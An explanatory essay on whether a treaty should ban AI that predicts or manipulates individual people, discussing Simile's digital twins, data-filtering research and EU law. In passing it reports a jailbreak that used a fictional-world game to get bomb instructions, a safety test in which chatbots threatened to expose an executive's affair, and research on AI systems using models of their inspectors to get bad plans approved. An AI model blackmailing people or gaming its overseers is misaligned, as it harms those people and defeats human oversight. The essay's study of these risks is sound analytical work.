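# Banning AI That Models or Influences Individual Minds, and Verifying Compliance

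## What the proposed ban is about

Some AI systems predict what a particular person will think or do, and others change what people think or do. A treaty could prohibit one or both kinds, as earlier treaties prohibit chemical and biological weapons. No treaty in force does so, and people disagree about whether one should. Simile, a young company in Palo Alto, California, sells an AI system that predicts what particular people will think or do and helps its customers influence people.

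### Simile and its twins

Joon Sung Park launched Simile in 2025, while finishing a doctorate in computer science at Stanford. Its product is the "agentic twin", an AI stand-in for a real person that answers questions as that person would. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, a reprint of a New York Times report, traces the product back to two-hour interviews with 1,000 people representative of the broader population. In Latent Space's *Simulation*, a podcast interview, Park said the interviewers asked people to tell the story of their lives because details such as a childhood memory or a first love prove informative in ways that are hard to predict. About two weeks later, the same people filled in surveys, took personality tests and played economic games. The researchers then compared what each person did with what their twin had predicted.

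Simile's best-known customer is CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, which questioned twins instead of patients to learn what would make people more likely to take their prescribed drugs. Millions of patients never collect their prescriptions, and many others stop taking them partway through. According to Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'*, CVS and Simile made the twins from 2.9 million responses that more than 400,000 people had agreed to give, covering over 200 behavioural scenarios. That is about seven responses per person, far less than a two-hour interview would provide. Press accounts differ on how many twins CVS runs. The New York Times reports 400,000, while Healthcare Brew (2026) reports "more than 100,000".

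On July 30, 2026, Simile announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. CVS's venture capital arm is one of the investors, so CVS's praise for the product should count for slightly less. The company says its twins are 85 to 99 percent accurate, though The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) points out that these are Simile's own figures and that critics doubt the whole premise.

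To use a twin, a customer gives the model a description of a person or group and a stimulus, such as a survey question, a web page or the wording of a reminder. The model returns a predicted response. The customer can then change the wording, run the model again as many times as it likes, and send real patients whichever version did best. Used this way, the prediction becomes a tool for changing behaviour. CVS Health advertises this use, saying that a company can find out what "resonates" before it launches a marketing campaign.

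Park told Latent Space that most decision-makers have little use for a forecast that their sales will collapse in two quarters. They are paying to find out "how can we shape the future?" For the same reason, he thinks the most valuable training data come from randomised controlled trials, which treat similar groups differently in one respect to find out what causes people to act differently. In IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026), a CVS executive made the same point, saying the twins get at "not just predicting what they'll do, but why."

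Getting patients to take their pills is a benign use of influence, but the procedure would work the same way for a payday loan advertisement or an attack on a political candidate. Park said that Simile had not yet worked deeply in politics, that there was certainly demand, and that the company wanted guardrails in place before it served that market. That choice does not bind Simile's several competitors.

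Simile recruits the people it models with their consent and pays them in some form, but most of the patients who eventually receive the winning message are different people. The message can work on these patients even if nobody has modelled them individually.

Simile's ambitions go well beyond pharmacies. *The Simulation Company*, Simile's February 2026 funding announcement, described a model that would predict human behaviour "in any situation, at any scale", and listed customers who already use Simile's product to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcome of lawsuits and test policy changes. Park's stated vision is to simulate all eight billion people on Earth in five or ten years, up from tens or hundreds of thousands today.

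### The terms

A *model of a person* is an AI system that predicts the beliefs, choices or behaviour of one identified individual. One kind is a *digital twin*, usually a language model that draws on someone's interview, survey answers or records to answer questions in their place. The term also covers more ordinary systems, such as a bank's scoring tool that estimates whether a particular applicant will repay a loan.

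The definition covers only models of "one identified individual." Simile trains two separate models, one for individuals and one for populations, and only the first fits the definition. Models of invented people don't fit it either. Latent Space's hosts brought up a project by the Chinese company Tencent that generated a billion invented personas without interviewing anyone. A simulation with eight billion such personas would contain no model of any actual person, while one with eight billion digital twins would contain a model of everybody. Park thinks invented personas miss too much detail about real people to be reliable, which is why Simile keeps recruiting participants.

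An *influence system* is an AI system that someone designs or uses to change what people believe or do. The definition includes use because the same software can be an influence system in one setting and not in another. A chatbot that helps a student with algebra is not an influence system in any meaningful sense, but it becomes one if a campaign instructs it to win over undecided voters. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video on a platform, usually both models and influences individuals, because it predicts what each user will click on and arranges the feed so that the user stays longer.

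Influence includes both persuasion and manipulation. *Persuasion* means changing someone's mind by means they could notice and assess, such as arguments and evidence. *Manipulation* means changing someone's mind or behaviour by deceiving them, or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. A chatbot persuades a patient if it tells her that stopping her blood pressure tablets raises her risk of a stroke and shows her the evidence, since she can check the claim or ask her doctor. It manipulates her if it makes up a warning from her doctor. Many cases are less clear. If the chatbot sends the true warning at eleven at night because it has worked out that she is most anxious then, people could reasonably disagree about whether that is persuasion or manipulation.

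*Personalisation* means fitting a message to what the sender knows or infers about its recipient. It can serve persuasion, as when a patient who worries about money is told about the cheaper generic drug, or manipulation, as in the eleven o'clock warning. Personalisation is also separate from modelling. CVS could test a reminder on every twin it has and then send every customer the same text, which would not be personalised.

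A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many tasks it was not specifically built for, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone can use one to make a rough model of their neighbour in a few minutes, by giving it the transcript of a long interview with the neighbour and asking how the neighbour would vote. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Park argues that prompting has limits and that some knowledge of human behaviour has to go into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. His team fine-tuned a model on the results of a large collection of social science experiments from the Open Science Framework, a public platform where scientists register their hypotheses in advance. He reports that this significantly improved the model's predictions of what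 people do.

### What a prohibition treaty contains

A treaty that bans something must define what the ban covers. For AI that models people, the drafters would have to decide whether to include only Simile's twins or the bank's scoring tool as well. The treaty must also set out obligations, which are the things each state promises to do or not to do. Treaties bind states, and Simile is a company, so each government would have to promise to pass laws to control the companies on its territory.

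Exemptions allow some uses of a prohibited technology, either because nearly everybody wants to keep them, as with medical research, or because governments insist on keeping them for themselves, above all in defence and intelligence. Verification is how states find out whether the others are complying. It ranges from a written report every few years to foreign inspectors visiting factories, as happens under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Finally, enforcement covers what happens to a state that breaks the rules, from a formal complaint to sanctions.

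The ban's definition, exemptions and verification depend on one another. A broad definition covers a lot of harmless software, so it needs many exemptions. A wide exemption can make verification ineffective. For example, if the treaty exempts anything done for national security, a government may claim that purpose for any forbidden system an inspector finds.

### The law as it stands

The existing treaty nearest to the proposed ban is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) contains the full text and an introduction by a lawyer who took part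 in the drafting.

The convention defines AI very broadly, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". That includes digital twins, scoring tools, recommenders and chatbots. The obligations are much softer. Parties must adopt measures that seek to protect people's "ability to freely form opinions", which is clearly relevant to influence systems. Only one paragraph, Article 16(4), addresses prohibition. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures for certain uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state therefore decides for itself whether any use warrants a ban, and a government that assessed digital twins and found them acceptable would have complied with Article 16(4).

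The convention has large exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state can choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

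The convention does not provide for international inspections. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and sets up its own independent body to oversee compliance. Parties negotiate disputes and can leave on a little over three months' notice. When the first states signed, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported that lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird had said the convention had "no strict enforcement criteria". It also cited Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought the national security exemption weakened the treaty further. However, the drafters were writing a general framework for AI and human rights and had not been asked for a weapons-style ban.

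The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect three months or slightly more after five parties have ratified it, at least three of which must be member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the European Union, which joined on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three required from member states. China, Russia and India have not signed.

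The convention currently changes nothing for Simile, an American company, because the United States has signed but not ratified it. Some domestic and regional laws go further, notably Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative systems, but only within the EU.

### Three positions

One position is that states should agree on a *modelling ban*, which would prohibit building or training AI to predict individual people, whatever the purpose. A second is that they should agree on an *influence ban*, which would prohibit using AI to manipulate people but leave prediction legal. A third is that there should be no international ban, and each country should deal with harmful uses through its own laws.

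Much of the argument depends on whether predicting people can be separated from influencing them in practice. Simile's customers buy predictions largely to influence people, whereas a bank that scores a loan application may not want to change the applicant's mind. If a good model of a person reliably lets its owner steer that person, a ban that allows such models starts too late. Otherwise, banning them gives up a lot of useful software for little protection. How well AI can now predict or influence people also matters, because a treaty against a weak technology would have immediate drawbacks and few benefits.

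The other disputes are about whether a ban could work even if it were desirable. It would need a definition that covers digital twins without also covering every credit score and every chatbot with a good memory. Enforcers would have to detect violations even though a rough model of a person can consist of an interview transcript and a question typed into an ordinary language model. Governments would also have to give up a capability that their own intelligence services might want. A treaty that only requires them to consider a ban has so far received one ratification.

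## The case for banning AI that models individual minds

The writers who come closest to arguing for a modelling ban all think an AI system that understands people well is dangerous even before anyone misuses it. Martin Skladany, a law professor and the only one to propose a treaty, worries about companies and governments that want to manipulate the public. A pseudonymous blogger called trevor worries about social media companies, and three AI safety researchers worry about AI systems that deceive their developers. None of them wants to outlaw predicting identified individuals as such, so each argument only partly supports a modelling ban.

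### Datarails

*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, a November 2025 essay by Skladany in the magazine Noema, calls for "datarails", rules about what developers may not put into a model's training data. The word is a play on guardrails, the usual name for limits on what a model may output.

He wants lawmakers to start with two fields, behavioural economics and neuroscience. Behavioural economics studies how people's choices depart from those of a perfectly rational person. His examples include loss aversion (people mind losing ten pounds more than they enjoy gaining ten), anchoring (the first number someone hears shifts their later guesses towards it), framing effects, herd behaviour and present bias. His examples from neuroscience include work on how rewards, punishments and time pressure affect decisions. He expects the list of fields to grow, and suggests research on childhood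 development as an uncontroversial addition.

Skladany's main argument is that programmers will never foresee every trick for getting around a model's safeguards, whereas it is "much more straightforward to review data training sets before they are used". AI companies train on almost everything they can get and then try to stop the model from repeating the dangerous parts. ChatGPT's developers tried to keep it from giving out bomb-making instructions, but a hacker got the instructions anyway by proposing a game set in a fictional world where the safeguards did not apply.

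This argument is stronger for manipulation than for bombs. A bomb recipe is easy to recognise, but a chatbot that nudged its users towards a candidate over several months might never write a sentence that a filter or a person would flag. Skladany compares this to fake news that mixes repeated falsehoods into mostly accurate reporting. If nobody can recognise the harmful output, checking outputs is not much use, and it makes sense to intervene earlier.

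He would allow exceptions for some medical and public health research and for specialised educational tools, with a firewall between these programs and other AI systems, the internet and other training data. The limit on training data would be hard to meet, because language models need to learn from enormous amounts of general text to be useful. A tutoring program trained on behavioural economics but cut off from other training data could hardly be a language model. A hospital that wanted to use digital twins to find out why patients stop taking their tablets would have the same problem.

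Skladany writes only briefly about the treaty itself. He names two tasks, building momentum and enforcing the result, and cites gene editing and nuclear weapons as technologies on which international restrictions have held. In the United States, he would require AI companies to document what they left out. He also thinks foreign companies would follow American datarails to keep their American customers, though he doesn't expect the Trump administration to adopt any.

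Datarails would forbid training on certain research but not modeling a person. Simile could still interview someone for two hours and sell answers from their digital twin, although it would probably have to stop fine-tuning its model on social science experiments. Banks could still score loan applicants. But developers would have to retrain every general-purpose model, including those that nobody uses to predict anyone. Skladany accepts that retraining takes a lot of resources but calls the claim that it is nearly impossible "a smoke screen".

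### Weaknesses that no textbook lists

*We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, a 2023 post by trevor on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, starts from the idea that any mind produced by evolution has exploitable flaws because it now operates in an environment it did not evolve for. Finding those flaws requires close observation of a very large number of people, which social media companies have. Each time someone scrolls past a post, the phone records how their finger speeds up and slows down. One such recording is noise, but trevor thinks that across billions of hours of use, differences of a few milliseconds show which ideas attract, bore or frighten which kinds of people.

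The second step is automated trial and error. A "multi-armed bandit" algorithm tries several versions of something, such as the order of posts in a feed, and shifts more users to whichever version is working best. Nobody has to know why a version works, because the algorithm, in trevor's words, "will keep trying until it finds something that works". A follow-up post from January 2024, *(4 min read) An intuitive explanation of the AI influence situation*, explains why users might not notice. People who feel manipulated use a platform less, and companies measure use very carefully, so the same process that selects effective techniques also removes the ones people can detect.

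The mechanism is plausible, and companies often run tests of this kind. The claims about its power are much weaker. trevor writes that manipulation has been getting ten times more effective every four years, but gives no measurement for this. The main example is the "clown attack", in which a platform makes an idea seem disreputable by showing users foolish people who believe it. As one commenter pointed out, this is an old trick. Another thought the search for undiscovered flaws was unnecessary, since demagogues and cult leaders have used effective methods for a century and human brains are still vulnerable to them. If so, an AI system could learn the known methods from a source such as a biography of Mussolini, and would need only to carry them out cheaply and on a large scale.

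As a remedy, trevor asks people to cover their webcams, keep smartphones out of the bedroom and away from sensitive conversations, and spend less time on social media. These measures are voluntary, but anyone who accepts the argument and wants a ban should want a different one from Skladany's. A feed that learns from scrolling doesn't need a textbook on loss aversion, so the ban would have to prohibit collecting behavioural records or using them to train predictive systems.

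### AI that knows little about people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, discusses future AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. Kumar worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make such systems safe. They use "human models" to mean anything a system learns about what people want, approve of or do, whether or not it concerns an identified individual.

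Supporters' best argument for a ban is that human inspection is less reliable when an AI system can model its inspectors. Suppose a system designs a public transport network for a new city, and human experts approve the plan. If the system knows a lot about transport and very little about people, the experts' approval is good evidence that the plan is sound. If it also has an accurate model of what experts approve of, it may have used some of its skill to make the plan look good. The inspection is then no longer independent of the plan, so approval is weaker evidence, just as a test score is weaker evidence of a pupil's knowledge if the pupil has practised on past papers.

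Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose one plan in ten is good, and good plans always pass inspection. Suppose also that without a model of its inspectors, 5 percent of a system's bad plans pass by chance. A plan that passes then has a 69 percent chance of being good, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69. If a model of the inspectors raises that 5 percent to 50, the chance drops to 18 percent, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

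Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about ordinary programming errors. Getting a plus or minus sign wrong in a puzzle-solving system makes it bad at puzzles, but the same mistake in a system built around human preferences could make it work against those preferences. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they wrote, meaning that a small change turns one into the other. They offered no experiment to support this claim, though experiments can test it. They also worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

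Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that avoiding human models is difficult. An AI that plans train services will plan badly if it knows nothing about passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who wrote them. It is hard to tell a machine what to do without some model of what people want. A system that people supervise closely will also tend to learn about its supervisors. Kumar and Garrabrant called for researchers to work more on safe AI without human models, but they described their arguments as "not intended to be decisive" and did not propose a ban.

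Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human modelling should be done very well if it is a good idea, and preferably not at all if it is a bad one. This is awkward for Skladany, because Datarails would produce something in between, a model trained on nearly everything people have written except the research on human weaknesses. Kumar and Garrabrant also expected an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds to learn much less about people than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading language models all learn from human text.

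Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Garrabrant worked, described a more extreme design in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI safety. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing people's inner mental lives. The designers would prevent this system from "modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models", so it could have only a crude picture of human behaviour. It would still understand materials and machines well enough to do important work. It would be poorly equipped to manipulate its programmers and less likely to create simulated people who suffer. The restriction might also make it harder for the system to improve itself.

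This would forbid more than any other idea here, but it would apply only within one machine and bind no company or state. It would also be very hard to build, because designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the system was modelling a human, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans", which covers most of the Earth's surface. Arbital mentions the possibility that a system would try to open a new area of human modelling every second and a person would have to check each one. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would have the same difficulty detecting human modelling from outside the system.

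Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted in a comment on the entry that the idea would ever matter. He said it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety, and that it would take a very well coordinated world. He also thought the gain in safety was small, because an AI that is safe only as long as it never starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble some other way. A treaty is an attempt to provide the coordination he thought was missing. It doesn't address his second objection, but that objection has less force against the worries of trevor and Skladany, who see the danger as coming from the owner of an AI that is working as intended.

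### Would a model learn it anyway?

The obvious objection to datarails is that the research on human weaknesses describes tactics people use every day. Hotel websites announce that only two rooms are left, shops print a crossed-out higher price above the real one, and children ask for a big present first so that the one they want seems modest. A model could learn how people respond to these tactics from advertisements, novels and arguments between couples, even if its training data never included the terms "anchoring" or "loss aversion". Skladany begins his essay with a safety test in which chatbots threatened to expose an executive's affair. Blackmail is a standard plot in crime fiction, so it is hard to see how removing neuroscience journals from the training data would have prevented those threats.

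Skladany agrees that AI might work out the same weaknesses by itself from how people communicate, but he treats this as a future possibility and says it is no excuse for letting AI companies off now. That is a reasonable argument against doing nothing, but recommender systems already learn what holds people's attention from clicks and viewing times, without any text about psychology.

There is some direct evidence for language models. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified City 50337. Afterwards, the model could often work out that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In other experiments, models inferred how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or stated a mathematical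 function after training on pairs of inputs and outputs. The ability was unreliable, and models failed to learn some of the functions. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both were tested on, and both models are now old and weak.

This case differs from datarails because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to match a description to it. A model trained without the textbooks would have no existing concept of loss aversion to match. But manipulation doesn't require that concept. The model only has to predict that "don't lose your discount" will sell more insurance than "get a discount", even if it can never explain why.

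Skladany's best support may be Park's report that fine-tuning on social science experiments improved Simile's predictions. The base model had presumably already learned from a lot of ordinary writing, so if Park is right, the research adds something that conversation alone doesn't provide. Removing the research from training data would then make models somewhat worse at predicting people. It is unclear how much worse, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the general question of whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that passed a filter as unresolved.

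### Experiments on filtering training data

Researchers have tried something very like datarails on biology and medicine. The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to keep useful knowledge about biological weapons out of a language model, even after people fine-tuned its publicly released weights (parameters). They listed technical terms from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. A gentler version used a small classifier model to check whether some of the suspect documents were dangerous. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

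On the harder of two sets of questions about hazardous biology, the filtered models scored no better than chance, yet they matched an unfiltered model on general knowledge. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, which supports Skladany's view that reviewing data in advance is practical. When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred.

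Later work has improved on the method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents only made it as bad as a model trained with about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, though they warned that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also adjusted the model every 50 training steps to make it worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09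 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

Those ratios are large, but they compare small amounts of text. Two million tokens is about twenty books, and 0.10 million is about one. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered virus data out of AI models that work with proteins and found that they could restore the lost ability for about $80 of computing time. They also estimated that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had said that data would be the real obstacle. The hazardous biology papers they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be even harder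 to assemble. Someone restoring a model's knowledge of behavioural economics would not face that obstacle, because any university library has plenty of books on the subject.

There is a deeper reason to doubt that the results carry over. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Skladany cites Chinese censorship of the Tiananmen Square protests as proof that governments can hide a subject, but the protests are the kind of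 subject that suits filtering, with a date, a place and names to search for. The technical content of behavioural economics probably suits it too, and a filter could very likely produce a model that couldn't define the endowment effect. But knowing that a frightened person will pay for reassurance doesn't come from a small subset of documents, and I expect a model would pick it up from almost any large collection of human writing.

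The side effects would also be different. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, suppressing medicine did the most damage to biology, the most closely related subject, and much less to everything else. The subjects most closely related to behavioural economics include teaching, negotiation, nursing and most of literature. Filtering can be selective in favourable cases. Maiwald and colleagues found that a protein model trained without data on one family of viruses did not fill that gap by learning from the others, but families of viruses are easier to separate than the ways people write about one another.

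Researchers could test datarails fairly directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with the behavioural research and one without, and comparing how well they predict and persuade people. If there were no difference, there would be little reason to adopt the proposal, while a large difference would answer the main objection to it. The filtering experiments so far have used biology and medicine, not behavioural research.

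No rule about training data would stop someone from pasting a neighbour's interview into a chatbot and asking how the neighbour would vote. A language model's knowledge of a private person probably comes from a handful of documents, and filtering training data removes that kind of knowledge well, but a user can supply the documents again. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer to a biology question, the models used it and answered well.

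## The case for banning harmful influence and leaving prediction legal

Someone who pastes a neighbour's interview into a chatbot and learns how the neighbour would probably vote has been nosy, but hasn't yet done much harm. The harm comes if they use the answer to trick or frighten the neighbour into voting differently. Supporters of an influence ban therefore want to outlaw using AI to manipulate people, with or without a model of them, and keep prediction legal. CVS could still question its digital twins, and banks could still score loan applicants.

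Existing law supports a ban on harmful influence far more than it supports a ban on modelling. A human rights treaty already protects freedom of thought, and the European Union has prohibited some manipulative AI since February 2025. But these laws were not designed to stop states from manipulating one another's citizens, and they are poorly suited to that purpose.

### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Under the treaty, a government may limit speech to protect public safety or the rights of others, but it may never interfere with what people think, even in an emergency.

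The right to freedom of thought has had very little practical effect. *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* (Shaheed, 2021) was the UN's first comprehensive attempt to work out what the right covers. It found that the committee that hears complaints under the covenant had considered freedom of thought at most once, and usually decided such cases on other grounds. The covenant doesn't define "thought", and one submission to Shaheed described freedom of thought as "the only human right without any real application".

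Shaheed distinguished three ways of wrongly altering someone's thoughts. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification acts directly on the brain, such as by drugging someone without their consent. Manipulation, the main target of an influence ban, works through a person's own psychology. Ordinary persuasion is allowed. The covenant's drafters reasoned that its protection against coercion should not apply to "moral or intellectual persuasion", and parents, advertisers and governments try to change people's minds every day.

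The law protects freedom of thought absolutely, which makes the definition of manipulation unusually important. With most rights, a court can find that an advertisement interferes with someone slightly and then ask whether the interference is justified. Interference with freedom of thought can never be legally justified, so if a court counted a chocolate advertisement as manipulation, no public benefit could make it lawful. Courts therefore have a strong reason to define manipulation narrowly.

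Shaheed suggested judging each case by several factors, including whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence, how unequal the two sides were in power, and whether the influence caused harm. The first three count against the true warning that reaches the patient at her most anxious hour. She agreed to reminders but not to their timing, she cannot know why the message came when it did, and the company knows far more about her than she knows about it. But the message probably does her good. Shaheed reported that commentators disagree about how much harm matters. Some use it to distinguish manipulation from permissible influence. Others think that harm only makes a violation worse, and that undermining someone's judgement can be wrong even when the result is good.

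The right to freedom of thought also gives some support to a modelling ban. If nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts, it seems odd to let a company work them out from data. Shaheed answered that predictive systems do not reveal "actual" thoughts, but he thought that punishing people for inferred thoughts could violate the right whether or not the inference was correct. He cited reports that Chinese authorities use emotion detection to infer "criminal" states of mind, and scholars' worry that employers might punish workers for thinking about joining a union. The wrong in these cases is how someone uses the prediction. That use isn't manipulation, so a treaty that prohibited only manipulation would leave it legal.

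Spain's Constitutional Court has gone further. Shaheed noted that it found that political microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor what individuals or small groups see, threatens "ideological freedom". The court protected voters by striking down a law that let parties collect data on people's political opinions, which stopped the modelling before any message went out.

Still, the experts Shaheed consulted warned against "knee-jerk legislation" that would ban every alteration of thought, because it might block legitimate persuasion or new medical treatments.

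### Ministers and UNESCO

The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) is an early official statement of the case against manipulative AI. In it, ministers from the member states warned that machine learning tools could increasingly predict people's choices and influence their emotions and thoughts, "sometimes subliminally". They regarded prediction as part of the danger because it helps a system's owner find individual weaknesses. But they asked governments for legal guarantees against manipulation and did not ask them to outlaw prediction.

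The ministers left manipulation undefined and asked governments to start public debates about where to draw the line. They suggested that it might include influence that is subliminal, exploits vulnerabilities or "cognitive biases", or encroaches on independent decision-making. This is very broad, since a hotel website's warning that only two rooms are left exploits a cognitive bias, as does much ordinary salesmanship.

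In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, the devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding. It is relevant to AI that models people because it also covers data that can be used to infer mental states, even if no brain device collected them. UNESCO's examples are eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance. A recording of someone's eye movements over a social media feed would therefore fall under the recommendation. A two-hour interview about someone's life probably would not, since the examples are all bodily measurements, although the wording is loose enough that someone could argue it does.

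UNESCO's neurotechnology recommendation mostly restricts uses. According to *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, UNESCO asks states to prohibit recommender systems from using neural data for manipulative purposes, to restrict its use for "nudging", and to ban neurotechnology for marketing to people in their sleep. The recommendation is stricter about workplaces, where it calls for states to stop employers from collecting neural data, or data that allows inferences about mental states, for any purpose workers have not agreed to. This limits modelling, but only where workers have not consented.

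### How the EU bans manipulation

The EU's AI Act is binding, and Article 5 lists the practices it prohibits outright. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. Simile would have to obey it if it sold twins there.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation. A regulator has to establish three things, all of them necessary.

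The first is that the system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". An image flashed too quickly to see would be subliminal, and a made-up warning from the patient's doctor would be deceptive.

The technique must also aim at, or result in, distorting behaviour by significantly reducing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. According to Freshfields, a law firm, these effects need only be likely. The ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This is important for feeds and reminders that improve by trial and error, because it is possible that no employee chose the message.

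Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Freshfields reports that the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The chatbot deceived the patient into taking her blood pressure tablets, which is good for her, so its made-up warning does not meet this condition. Article 5 would probably permit the warning, though other laws might not. If the chatbot invented a warning to sell her a useless supplement instead of her tablets, all three elements would be present.

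Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a web page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives as examples a toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges and systems that target older people with scams.

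In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its reading of these bans in *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are non-binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out, so a court could read the bans differently. They say that the bans do not cover lawful persuasion, or manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, and that personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an online guide, similarly concludes that a recommender feed designed to hold people's attention is "not automatically caught".

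Prediction remains legal under this approach. A company may build a detailed model of a customer and use it to send the most effective honest message at the most effective time, unless a regulator can show that the result was manipulative and seriously harmful.

### The predictions that the EU does ban

Three other parts of Article 5 do restrict prediction. None of them prohibits building a model of a person as such.

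The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or by their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a setting unrelated to where the data came from. For example, a landlord could break the ban by rejecting tenants because an AI system gave them low scores for their social media posts. Scoring bank applicants by their repayment records would not break it, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page classes credit scoring as a high-risk use, which is legal but regulated.

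The ban on crime prediction is closer to a modelling ban, because it prohibits assessing the risk that a particular person will commit an offence. But it applies only to assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban would be easy to avoid if adding one relevant fact to a profile meant that the assessment was no longer based "solely" on profiling. Courts would have to decide whether it does.

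The third restriction prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies without proof that the inference harmed or manipulated anyone. The usual justification is that emotion recognition is unreliable and that workers and pupils can't easily refuse it. However, the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. An employer who built digital twins of its staff from old survey answers, and used them to predict whether each worker would join a union, would not be using biometric data. The ban on social scoring might cover the employer if it then treated those workers badly, but the prediction itself would be legal under Article 5.

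The best existing model of an influence ban already limits some prediction where one side has a lot of power over the other, as police, employers and schools do. Supporters of an influence ban could accept a few such exceptions and still keep prediction legal in general. They would probably need to, because punishing someone for a predicted thought is wrong but isn't manipulation.

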